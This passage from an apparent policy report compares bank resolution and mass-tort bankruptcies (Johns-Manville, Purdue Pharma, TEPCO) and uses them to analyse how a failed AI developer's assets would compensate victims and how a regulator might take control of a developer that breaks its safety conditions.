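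Another test compares costs before and after the least-cost rule was introduced in January 1992. After similar adjustments, costs were 7.9 percentage points lower in the second half of 1992 than in the second half of 1991. The FDIC also began to sell insured deposits separately, in 2 of 35 failures in the first three months of 1992 and 31 of 65 in the second half. Banks were still under serious strain, so the lower costs did not simply reflect calmer times. However, the size of the drop depends on the dates compared. Costs were only 2.5 points lower in the six months after the change than in the six months before it, a difference that could be due to chance.

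The bids are more direct evidence of what the FDIC prefers. Uninsured depositors lost money in 38 failures between 2008 and 2022. The FDIC's published records show only two of these failures in which the agency turned down an offer that would have protected them. Usually there was no such offer, often because of fraud. Ohlrogge found evidence of major fraud at 12 of the 38 banks, compared with 2 of 76 similar banks whose uninsured depositors lost nothing. If the FDIC accepts nearly every offer that covers all depositors, price alone is unlikely to decide the outcome. But the agency would not confirm that its published list of bids is complete.

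### Why the FDIC might prefer to protect everyone

Habit may be part of the explanation, since so many banks failed after 2008 that the FDIC may have lacked the staff to sell their assets piece by piece, and whole-bank sales may then have become routine. According to the agency's own history, by mid-2009 it often offered bidders only a whole-bank sale with loss sharing. Senior staff also believed that quick sales would help markets recover. Ohlrogge objects that the FDIC is not allowed to pay more for the sake of financial stability unless it invokes the systemic risk exception.

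The agency also has a reason to choose a known cost over an uncertain one that is lower on average. In an earlier version of the study, Ohlrogge (2023) gives an example in which a buyer will take a whole bank at a cost to the FDIC of $10. If the FDIC instead pays the insured depositors and sells the assets itself, it has an even chance of losing nothing or losing $15, for an average cost of $7.50. But if it loses the $15, critics can point to the cheaper offer it rejected, and nobody will praise it for having chosen the option with the lower average cost.

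Congress has had to correct the FDIC's tendency to protect uninsured depositors before. Between 1945 and 1951, no uninsured depositor lost money in a bank failure, because the FDIC did not think the law required it to choose the cheapest method. Senator J. William Fulbright challenged this at a confirmation hearing in 1951, and the agency agreed to start comparing costs. Uninsured depositors then lost money in more than half of failures until the mid-1970s. By the 1980s, rescues had become common again, and Congress responded with the least-cost test.

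Ohlrogge told NYU Law that the FDIC "has not been following the law", but his evidence can't prove this, and in the study he calls the evidence for a deliberate preference circumstantial. In *When Banks Fail, Why Do We Keep Bailing Out Uninsured Depositors?*, the columnist Coy's (2024) impression was that FDIC staff believe they are doing what Congress told them to do.

The FDIC has suggested that higher insurance limits left fewer uninsured deposits, so imposing losses on them would save little. Ohlrogge found that the drop in depositor losses remained when he controlled for the amounts of insured and uninsured deposits. He also found that the insurance limit had changed little after adjusting for inflation.

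The banks' accounts may also have been misleading. A regression can adjust only for the problems that a bank has reported. If banks that failed after 2008 had overstated the value of their loans more than banks that failed earlier, they would have reported more capital and still cost more to resolve, which is the pattern Ohlrogge found. Weak buyers may also have added to the cost. João Granja, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied failures from 2007 to 2013 and found that resolutions cost more when potential buyers were short of capital. But Ohlrogge notes that even the failures with the strongest potential buyers cost much more than those of 1992–2007.

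These objections cast more doubt on the $45 billion estimate than on the change in who bears losses. The estimate assumes that the FDIC could have kept resolving banks as cheaply as before, whereas the fall from 63 to 6 percent is a simple count of failures. Outside checks could help settle the reason for the fall, but the FDIC's inspector general audited the least-cost decision in only one of 536 failures between 2008 and 2022, compared with at least two of 27 between 2000 and 2007.

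If officials think uninsured depositors need protection, Ohlrogge wants them to obtain approval under the systemic risk exception and pay the depositors directly. The FDIC could then sell the bank's assets in whatever way raised the most money.

### Would officials use the Dodd-Frank powers in a panic?

A more basic doubt is whether officials will use the resolution procedure at all for the largest financial groups. Zhang argues that Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act is the wrong tool for a general panic. A receivership can deal with one failing company, but depositors elsewhere still don't know whether their own bank is next. In 1933, the government inspected banks across the country before letting them reopen, and Congress created deposit insurance. In 2008, the Federal Reserve's lending to individual markets calmed investors more than help for single companies had. Its emergency lending in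 2023 was also open to banks in general.

Resolution should work better when one company has made unusual mistakes. Zhang's examples are Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days in 1984, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Targeted rescues contained both crises. The FDIC promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and creditors, and 14 private firms put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund. These cases show that rescuing a single company can stop a panic from spreading, but not that the panic would have stopped if creditors had been forced to take losses, as Title II requires.

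Zhang also argues that officials under pressure have reason to choose a bailout over an untested procedure. They often can't tell at first whether a problem is confined to one bank. Silicon Valley Bank looked unusual because of its technology customers, uninsured deposits and bond losses, but rising interest rates had hurt other banks too, and withdrawals soon began at some of them. Wealthy investors were publicly demanding a rescue. An official who tried an untested procedure and failed could cause a recession, whereas bailouts had worked before. The Swiss authorities made a similar choice with Credit Suisse.

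Silicon Valley Bank filed a resolution plan in 2022, and Zhang thinks officials abandoned it when the bank failed. By the end of 2023, 163 institutions had filed 914 such plans with the FDIC. A GAO review of the plans' early years found that some companies spent as much as $105 million a year on them.

That seems too strong. The plan suggested selling the whole bank or parts of it, and the FDIC put the bank into receivership, ran it through a bridge bank and sold its deposits and loans to First Citizens Bank. But officials did abandon the limit on which depositors to protect. Title II would not have solved that problem by itself, because it does not cover insured banks. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was also not one of the eight parent companies that had to issue loss-absorbing debt for such an emergency.

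In *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, Zhang argues that Congress should extend the regime to "almost-too-big-to-fail" companies, which are somewhat smaller than the giants. Regulators could then practise when less is at stake. He argues that successful smaller cases would build both the skill and the political will to use the procedure on a larger company.

The FDIC, by contrast, generally prefers separate proceedings for a regional group's bank and its parent. It has handled bank failures for decades, and its staff would know many of the steps in a Title II receivership. But it has never tried to keep a global group's subsidiaries open while the parent is in receivership. A smaller company with most of its business in one US bank would give it little practice at doing so, so Zhang's proposal would help most if the test cases also had large operations outside the bank.

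### Creditors who can leave do better

Authorities can make shareholders bear losses more easily than depositors, because shareholders cannot drain the bank's cash by asking for their money back. Shareholders' losses depend mostly on whether the authorities close the bank or put it into resolution. The authorities did neither at Citigroup, and its shareholders kept a stake. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares because the authorities arranged a merger instead of a resolution.

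The promise that creditors will bear losses is least credible for those who can do the most damage by withdrawing their money. Large depositors can withdraw within hours, and imposing losses on them at one bank may lead customers of another to withdraw too. Bondholders can't easily do this because they usually have to wait until their bonds mature. They received no protection at Silicon Valley Bank or Signature Bank, and holders of the riskiest bonds lost everything at Banco Popular and Credit Suisse.

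Whether authorities keep to the rules affects how much reason shareholders and depositors have to watch a bank's risks. Ohlrogge cites studies finding that uninsured depositors monitored and disciplined banks in several periods. In his own data, uninsured deposits fall by more than half before a typical failure, to about 8.5 percent of all deposits in the bank's last quarter. Other research finds that countries with very generous deposit insurance tend to have more bank failures, though many of those countries regulate banks quite differently from the United States.

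In Fortune (2023), the economist Lawrence J. White argues that large depositors pay little attention until the last minute, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. If so, insuring all deposits would only slightly reduce the pressure depositors put on banks to limit risk. It would also let regulators publish bad news about a bank without fear of starting a run. Both accounts can be right, because depositors may leave a slowly failing bank over several years and still miss a risk that grows quickly.

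Bank bond prices are some indication of whether investors expect to bear losses if a bank fails. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and its bondholders would lose 60 percent of their money if it failed without a government rescue. They should ask for about 0.6 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond if they expect no rescue, but only about 0.3 points if they think the government would rescue them half the time. The prospect of a bail-in should therefore raise a risky bank's borrowing costs, which gives its owners a reason to take less risk.

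Kress puts the borrowing advantage of the largest US banks at 0.2 to 1 percentage point, which suggests that investors still expect government support. For the bank in this example, even complete confidence in a rescue would explain only 0.6 points. An advantage near the top of Kress's range would need a higher risk of failure than the example assumes, or another cause, such as bonds that are easier to sell. The estimates also do not isolate the effect of the resolution rules. A study that did so would have to track the same banks' borrowing costs before and after the rules changed, and compare bonds that a bail-in could write off with bonds it would spare.

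## What injured people recover when the company that harmed them fails

Unlike a bank's depositors or bondholders, people injured by a company usually can't protect themselves by withdrawing money early or asking for more interest. If the company fails, ordinary bankruptcy law also gives their claims low priority.

### Behind the lenders

In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders collect from their collateral first. The costs of the case, some unpaid wages and many taxes come next. Injured people normally share whatever remains with the company's other unsecured creditors, such as bondholders and suppliers. Congress has made an exception for people hurt by drunk drivers, whose claims rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts but still behind secured ones.

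Suppose a chemical company has assets of 60 after a gas leak. It owes 50 to a bank, which holds all those assets as collateral, and 100 to the people the leak injured. The bank collects its 50 in full. The injured people share the other 10, so they get 10 cents for each dollar they are owed.

Depositors at a failed US bank rank higher than people injured by a failed company, and their claims are much easier to pay quickly. The bank's records show what it owes each customer, whereas an injured person has to prove that the company is liable and then put a value on the harm. Bankruptcy halts the lawsuits that would settle those questions. Injured people keep any right they had to a jury trial, but trying thousands of claims one by one could take decades, so the two sides usually negotiate a fund with a schedule of payments.

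Some victims don't yet know they have been harmed when the company fails. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer 40 years after a person breathes it in. A company that pays everyone who is ill today may have nothing left for people who fall ill later, and those people can't vote on a bankruptcy plan or hire a lawyer to object to it. A bank receiver rarely faces this problem, because nearly all depositors are known on the day the bank closes.

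### Should injured people rank higher?

A lender can charge for the risk that a company will fail, or refuse to lend. *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, 1996) points out that people injured by the company can do neither. A company can therefore get a cheaper loan by offering a bank collateral, and part of the saving comes at the expense of people it may later injure. The bank also has less reason to check whether the company is careful, since it expects to be repaid even if the company fails.

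One remedy they considered would treat only part of a secured loan, such as three quarters, as secured and rank the rest with unsecured debts. Other scholars would rank injured people equally with secured lenders or ahead of them. The table applies each rule to the chemical company and shows how much extra interest the bank would need if it expected a 2 percent chance of such a leak each year.

| Rule | Bank recovers | Injured people recover | Extra interest on the loan |
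|---|---|---|---|
| Bank first | 50 | 10 | None |
| Three quarters of the loan secured | 40 | 20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Equal rank | 20 | 40 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Injured people first | 0 | 60 | 2 percentage points |

Under the last rule, the company pays an extra 1 a year in interest on its loan of 50. Injured people recover 1 a year more on average, because they have a 2 percent chance of receiving an extra 50. The higher interest is therefore mostly a cost that the victims used to bear. The owners can halve the extra interest by installing better valves, if these cut the chance of a leak to 1 percent and the bank can verify it.

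Lenders may not be able to tell a careful company from a careless one, and would then charge both for the risk or stop lending. Steven Schwarcz (1997), in *The Easy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, argued that secured loans often go to struggling companies that could not borrow otherwise. If the loan saves the company, unsecured creditors gain too. This is a good argument for protecting new loans to a company in trouble, but a weaker one for protecting loans to a healthy company that could borrow without collateral.

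The evidence that companies use secured loans to keep injured people from being paid is weak. Yair Listokin (2008), in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?*, found that companies with large injury liabilities had unusually little secured debt. This makes a deliberate strategy less likely, but it doesn't help people injured by a company that does have secured lenders.

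Shipping offers some evidence that lenders will accept ranking behind injured people. Under US maritime law, people injured by the negligent operation of a ship can have a claim on the ship itself that ranks ahead of its mortgage. Banks still lend against ships, and commonly require the owner to carry liability insurance. But insurers have centuries of experience with shipping accidents, so they can price that risk much more easily than the risk of an AI disaster.

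Britain has a limited version of the partial rule. If a lender has security over a company's changing pool of assets, such as its stock and unpaid invoices, the liquidator generally has to set aside part of that pool for unsecured creditors. That share is capped at £800,000 for most loans made recently, so it would make almost no difference in a mass disaster.

A higher rank also doesn't help injured people if the company has no assets. Lynn LoPucki (1996), in *The Death of Liability*, warned that a business can put its dangerous operations in one company and its valuable property in another. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, had proposed that shareholders pay any damages the company could not, in proportion to their holdings. An investor who owned 1 percent of the chemical company would owe 0.9 of the 90 left unpaid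 under the present ranking.

Joseph Grundfest (1992) objected in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom the courts could not reach. Raising the rank of injury claims avoids this problem because it needs no money from shareholders, but injured people can still recover only from what the company has left.

### Johns-Manville: shares for asbestos victims

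Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still solvent on paper but faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. Its bankruptcy plan took effect in 1988 and created a trust to pay current and future victims. In return, the court barred victims from suing the company.

The trust received cash, insurance money, bonds and half of the company's ordinary shares, with rights that could raise its stake to 80 percent. It therefore had large assets but little cash, and it could not sell so many shares quickly without driving down the price. It paid the first claimants the full agreed value of their claims and had almost run out of money by 1990. After a reorganisation, it began paying 10 percent of each claim's value in 1995 and cut this to 5 percent in 2001. People with the same disease therefore received very different amounts depending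 on when they claimed.

In 2001, Berkshire Hathaway bought Johns-Manville for about $1.9 billion, and most of the money went to the trust for its shares. The victims would have missed this recovery if the plan had liquidated the company in the 1980s.

The old shareholders kept a small stake. The chief executive who had taken the company into bankruptcy stayed in charge until 1986. The plan aimed to pay commercial creditors in full, so they did much better than later asbestos victims, even though both groups were unsecured.

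In 1994, Congress added this kind of trust to the Bankruptcy Code. At least 75 percent of the current claimants who vote must approve the plan, and the court must appoint a representative for future victims. The trust must also have the right, in specified circumstances, to take a majority of the shares of the company, its parent or a subsidiary. The provision covers only asbestos, so people harmed by an AI system could not use it.

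### Purdue Pharma: money from the owners

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2016. Nearly half of that went to taxes, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the withdrawals still left Purdue with far less money for the people it had harmed. Its most valuable asset in bankruptcy was arguably the right to sue its shareholders.

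Under Purdue Pharma's original bankruptcy plan, the Sacklers would have paid up to $6 billion for protection from opioid lawsuits, including suits by people who had not agreed to the deal. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy courts cannot give such protection to people who are not bankrupt themselves unless the claimants consent. Bankruptcy judges were still working out the ruling's consequences in 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

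State attorneys general negotiated a new settlement under which the Sacklers would pay more (NJBIZ's *NJ to get $125M from $7.4B nationwide opioid settlement*), though some had feared the family would pay less without full protection. The court approved the plan in November 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026 (Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026)).

*Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, published by Purdue's law firm, Davis Polk, puts the Sackler family's total contribution at up to $6.5 billion to $7 billion. The Sacklers paid the first $1.5 billion on the day the plan took effect. Three more payments, totalling $1.4 billion, are due by May 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. Much of the rest will therefore arrive later, on a schedule that lasts 15 years, according to NJBIZ.

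Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, or about 12 percent of the $7.4 billion Purdue opioid settlement. Most of the money goes to state and local governments for treatment and prevention, though some objectors wanted all of it to go to individuals. *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement* reported that people who can prove they had a prescription for a Purdue opioid should get about $8,000 to $16,000 each, before legal fees. People who became addicted to Purdue's drugs without a prescription, or who have lost the paperwork, may get nothing.

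The Sacklers lost the company, which handed its business to Knoa Pharma, a new firm owned by an independent foundation. But a congressional report in 2021 had put the family's wealth at $11 billion, so they could remain very rich after paying. In 2007, three Purdue executives had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over OxyContin's marketing, and none went to prison. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2020, but prosecutors charged no individuals in that case. Soon after the plan took effect, *Purdue Pharma*, from the bankruptcy site ElevenFlo, listed appeals and a contempt proceeding against Richard Sackler as still open.

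### TEPCO: a company kept alive to pay

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Japanese law made TEPCO liable for the damage without limit and regardless of fault, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for the plant. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required cover.

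Bankruptcy would have been a bad way to raise that money, because TEPCO had about ¥5 trillion of bonds outstanding, and a law on electricity companies ranked them ahead of ordinary unsecured claims, including those of evacuees. The government also wanted TEPCO to keep supplying power and working on the damaged reactors. It therefore set up a public fund that gives TEPCO the money to pay victims. The fund recovers this money over decades from TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators, and the companies' customers pay part of it through their electricity bills.

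In July 2012, the fund bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares and took just over half of the votes. By then, the existing shares had lost more than 90 percent of their value. The old shareholders stopped receiving dividends but still owned part of the company and could gain if it recovered. Bondholders lost nothing. A bank resolution would normally have made both groups bear losses before the public did.

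TEPCO's president resigned in 2011 and its chairman left the following year. Prosecutors declined to charge former executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. The executives were acquitted, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in March 2025. Shareholders sued separately, and a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than any individual has. A higher court overturned that order in June 2025.

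Many evacuees sued because they thought the official compensation was too low, and some won more. In a bankruptcy, TEPCO's victims would have had to compete with its bondholders for a fixed pool of assets. The state spared them this, but in doing so it also protected TEPCO's investors.

### What an AI developer's estate would hold

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of a leading AI developer's finances. OpenAI does not publish comparable accounts, and its share listing is not expected until 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

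Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz puts money on hand at $131 billion. The company then raised $91.6 billion in its share listing and another $26 billion from suppliers and partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, before costs (Anthropic (2026)). Using Tully's figure, the total is about $240 billion, nearly twice the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina. In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion, about a twelfth of what Anthropic now has, would bankrupt AI start-ups, with Anthropic as a possible exception.

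Injured people would have to share the cash with other creditors. Tully finds $630 billion in contracts for computing infrastructure, of which $441 billion (70 percent) cannot be cancelled. If Anthropic failed and stopped paying, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts. Unless their claims were secured, the suppliers would rank equally with injured people.

Suppose an AI system causes $200 billion of harm, Anthropic is liable for all of it, and its estate consists only of $240 billion in cash. How much the injured people recover depends heavily on how much of the computing capacity Anthropic had agreed to buy can be resold by its suppliers, since US law generally lets suppliers claim only for losses they could not reasonably avoid.

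| Suppliers' loss on the contracts | Total claims | Paid per dollar | Injured people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | 100 cents | $200 billion |
| A quarter, or $110 billion | $310 billion | 77 cents | $155 billion |
| All, or $441 billion | $641 billion | 37 cents | $75 billion |

If demand for computing were as strong as it is today, suppliers might lose little when a developer failed, because they could resell its capacity. But the disaster that ruined the developer could also frighten customers away from other developers or lead governments to restrict the most powerful models. The capacity would then be hard to resell, and suppliers' larger claims would leave less for victims. Bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent on buildings but has no similar limit for computing services or leased equipment.

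Anthropic has also issued convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Changes in their value caused most of the $80 billion loss the company reported for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice. Holders of unconverted notes would normally share a failed company's assets with injured people, but conversion makes them shareholders, who rank behind injured people.

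Insurance would add little to what injured people recover after a large disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company's combined liability cover exceeds $20 billion, a tenth of the harm in the example. Existing policies almost certainly also exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, two of the ways an AI system might cause damage on that scale.

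Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of others without limit. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a hospital that held such a promise and had paid patients harmed by Anthropic's model could seek the money back from the bankruptcy estate. US bankruptcy law generally rejects such a claim until the hospital has paid, which prevents the same injury from being counted twice.

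Injury suits against AI developers have so far been much too small to threaten the companies' survival. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more suits over deaths and mental health crises followed that November. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is about 0.6 percent of its current cash.

Damages from a catastrophe, however, could far exceed an AI company's cash. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even if courts awarded only $1 million for each death, the damages would total $1 trillion, about four times Anthropic's cash.

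Larger technology groups could pay more. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and owned data centres that a receiver could sell. But if only a subsidiary is liable, victims may be unable to collect from the parent.

### Assets that may not survive the disaster

Before its listing, investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, many times its cash. Nearly all of that value depends on future business. The company spent only $482 million on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents its computing power. A receiver would have few machines to sell, although Tully reports that the company has begun to buy chips for some data centres.

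A failed AI company's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A rival might pay billions for them in normal times. After a disaster, the weights might be what caused the harm, and a buyer would have to worry about new lawsuits, a government ban or a hidden fault. Newer models would also overtake them within months, so they could lose most of their value during a long court case. A receiver also couldn't safely sell them to just any high bidder.

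*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, found that few AI companies had gone bankrupt, so there is little experience to go on. Its main example, Builder.ai, faced allegations that people had done much of the work it attributed to AI. The paper concentrates on companies that build on someone else's model. These companies often hold only a licence they can't transfer. A leading developer owns its models but would face some of the same difficulties in selling them. It may have trained them on data whose licence restricts resale, and the buyer would need enough computing power to run them.

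Customer contracts are no more secure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection. A deadly accident would presumably do more damage. If revenue stopped, Anthropic would still have bills to pay, and computing alone cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

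Staff can leave even faster. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. After OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft, and he soon returned. Researchers at a failed developer would have similar offers, and much of what they know is not written down.

Giving victims shares, as Johns-Manville did, compensates them only if the company still has a business. Johns-Manville had insulation and other products to sell, and people in Tokyo still needed TEPCO's electricity. But many of an AI developer's customers could switch to a rival within days. A receiver would need to keep the safe parts of the business running from the first day, or injured people might recover little beyond the company's cash.

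## Taking control of an AI developer that broke its safety conditions

No US law appears to let an authority put an AI developer into receivership for breaking safety rules. To create such a power, Congress would have to decide which authority could step in, when it could do so, and what would happen to the developer's models. Bank law is a good guide to stepping in but is less useful for what comes afterwards, because an AI developer's models, unlike a failed bank's loans, could go on hurting people.

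### When to step in

Regulators can seize a bank that is still solvent. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1821* lists 13 grounds for appointing a conservator or receiver, and several concern the bank's conduct:

- hiding its records or refusing to show them to examiners
- wilfully violating a final order to stop a practice
- breaking the law or using unsafe practices in a way that is likely to cause insolvency or seriously harm depositors or the insurance fund
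- being in an unsafe condition to do business

In February 1990, regulators took over Franklin Savings Association in Kansas, although its owners said it was solvent and met every capital rule. According to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, Franklin's debts to depositors had grown from $200 million to $11 billion during the 1980s. About 35 percent of its assets were junk bonds and derivatives. Regulators found that it was operating unsafely, and an appeals court upheld the takeover.

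An AI law could use grounds for taking control similar to those in bank law, replacing depositors with the people a model might injure. The ground that covers a company hiding its records would need almost no change.

A breach of safety conditions alone would be too broad a trigger for a takeover, since owners could lose their company over a late report. A trigger based only on insolvency would apply to careful developers that had bad luck but not to careless ones with plenty of cash. It could also come too late, because courts may take years to set damages and owners can withdraw money in the meantime, as the Sacklers did from Purdue Pharma.

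A narrower trigger would require both a serious breach and harm that the developer probably can't pay for. Bank law already lets regulators act on a forecast, for example that losses will probably use up nearly all of a bank's capital.

In the made-up case from the beginning, the developer is worth 50 and pays only for harm between 5 and 20, so an accident can't cost it more than 15 while its cover lasts. If it forfeits the cover, it owes everything above 5 and becomes insolvent once the harm exceeds 55. Finding that a developer broke its safety conditions could therefore bankrupt it when it would otherwise have survived.

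A regulator's decision had a similar effect on Golden Pacific National Bank in New York in 1985. The bank had sold certificates it described as investments made on customers' behalf. As the Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) recounts, the Comptroller of the Currency decided they were deposits, so the bank needed assets to cover them. Rumours of the investigation started a run, and the Comptroller declared the bank insolvent.

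The safety conditions would have to be precise, because taking control of the developer would depend on finding a breach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises a proposed framework for relying on the term "severe risk" without defining it. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident is still unsettled. Courts can also overturn orders based on vague triggers, as when judges revoked FINMA's order to write off Credit Suisse's bonds.

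A law could limit takeovers to a short list of breaches, such as releasing a model that failed a required test, switching off required monitoring or lying to examiners. It would also have to specify how closely the breach must relate to the harm. Proving that a skipped test caused an accident could take years, but it would be odd to seize a developer for skipping a biological weapons test when its model had caused a power cut. As a compromise, the law could require only that the breach and the harm involve the same type of risk.

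### Act first, review later

Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, usually requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property. Banks are an exception, as *12 USC 203* confirms for national banks. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to seize a savings association and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because customers would lose confidence during an investigation. If the FDIC appoints itself conservator or receiver to protect its deposit insurance fund, the bank has 30 days to ask a court to remove the FDIC.

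Court review of a takeover may come too late to save the business. Regulators put Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California savings association, into conservatorship in November 1989 and liquidated most of it the following June. In March 1992, a court had still not decided whether the original takeover was lawful, according to the Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992).

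*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would involve a court much sooner. Senior officials could order a developer to stop work on a dangerous AI system or withdraw a model from service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. If it did not rule within a fixed period, the order would lapse.

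Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the government wins if the judge does not rule within 24 hours. ARI's version has the opposite default, which protects developers better, but a slow court could let a dangerous model back into use.

Congress could also require more court review for steps that are harder to reverse. The authority could immediately stop a model, freeze payments to shareholders and secure the model weights, because a court could later lift those orders. It would have to wait for a court to rule on the breach before cancelling shares, selling the company or deleting anything. This would work only if the court ruled within weeks, before customers and staff had left.

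### Who should take over

The public reinsurer has the most money at stake, which is a reason not to let it decide alone whether a developer broke its safety conditions. If the made-up developer causes harm of 100, a finding of breach saves the state 35 and costs the developer's owners the same amount. The FDIC has a similar conflict of interest when it appoints itself receiver to protect its deposit insurance fund, but it must first consult the bank's regulators.

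A separate safety regulator could determine that a developer broke its safety conditions. ARI proposes a permanent team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would oversee developers that have trained a model, or begun training one, with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Examiners, incident reports and whistleblowers could provide the evidence for a takeover.

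Other plans also focus on testing models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called for mandatory independent tests and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. According to Claims Journal (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, similar to Finra, which regulates US brokers. Such a body might attract good engineers because it could pay them more than an ordinary agency. But the companies it judged would also fund it, so a government official should probably make any finding that could lead to owners losing their company.

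Testing models and running a failed company require different skills. The FDIC knows how to handle claims, hire managers and sell businesses, but it has no experience securing model weights. The safety regulator could determine that a developer broke its safety conditions and then appoint an FDIC-style receiver, much as a bank's chartering authority appoints the FDIC.

The reinsurance contract could also give the authority some of its powers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that insurers, investors and cloud providers make supervision a condition of cover, money and computing power. But it warns that a laboratory facing a costly stop order could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. Bank law partly addresses this problem by allowing the takeover of a bank that loses its deposit insurance. An AI law could likewise allow the takeover of a developer that leaves the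 scheme during an investigation, but the law would still have little force over computers and staff in another country.

### Planning for a developer's failure

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes borrowing safety buffers, stress tests and coordinated response plans from post-2008 financial regulation. A developer's resolution plan would also need practical details that a receiver could use on the first night:

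- where every copy of the model weights is, and who can open or delete it
- which hospitals, utilities and government agencies depend on each model, and how quickly they could switch
- how to withdraw one model without stopping the others
- which engineers the receiver would need, and what it could offer them to stay
- how much cash the company needs each week

The receiver would also need the power to hold the developer's suppliers to their contracts. Carpenter and Contino note that the FDIC can enforce most of a failed bank's contracts. If the receiver had no similar power, a cloud provider could end its contract as soon as the developer failed, and a developer that rents its computers would have nothing to run its models on.

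At the rate Anthropic was spending in mid-2026, six months of computing would cost about $11 billion. If customers left, much of that money would come from the cash also needed to pay injured people, so a good plan would show how to shrink the service quickly.

Plans help only if officials use them, and Zhang thinks officials did not use them in March 2023. A safety regulator could reduce that risk by making developers rehearse the plans, for example by switching a hospital to a backup model on an ordinary weekday.

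### What to do with the models

Once in control, the receiver could combine several options or move from one to another.

| Option | Safety | Customers | Weights and staff | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge company runs everything | Poor if nobody has found the fault | Keep the full service | Weights stay put, but staff may leave | The developer survives for now |
| A bridge company withdraws the unsafe model | Better if the other models don't share the fault | Some must switch models | The receiver keeps the withdrawn weights as evidence, and most staff still have work | The developer survives for now |
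| Sale to a rival | Depends on the buyer | Usually keep a service | The buyer gets the weights and can offer staff shares | One developer fewer |
| Public ownership | Less commercial pressure, but the state would supervise itself | Keep a service if funding lasts | The state controls the weights, but pay may fall | A separate developer survives |
| Shutdown | Best for copies the receiver controls | Lose the service | The receiver can lock away the weights, but the team breaks up | One developer fewer |

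In most cases, the best starting point seems to be to withdraw the unsafe model while a bridge company runs the rest of the business. Hospitals would not lose every service overnight, and the receiver would have time to find out what went wrong. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, so others might have the same fault. If investigators could not rule out further serious harm, the receiver would have to shut down everything except the uses where stopping was more dangerous than continuing.

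Withdrawing a model works only if the developer controls all the copies. *Who Can Say No?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they have been released. If the developer has published the weights, or thieves have copied them, a takeover could still raise money for victims but could not stop the model.

The receiver should also keep a secure copy of any model it withdraws. Injured people may need it to prove their claims, and researchers may need it to find the fault.

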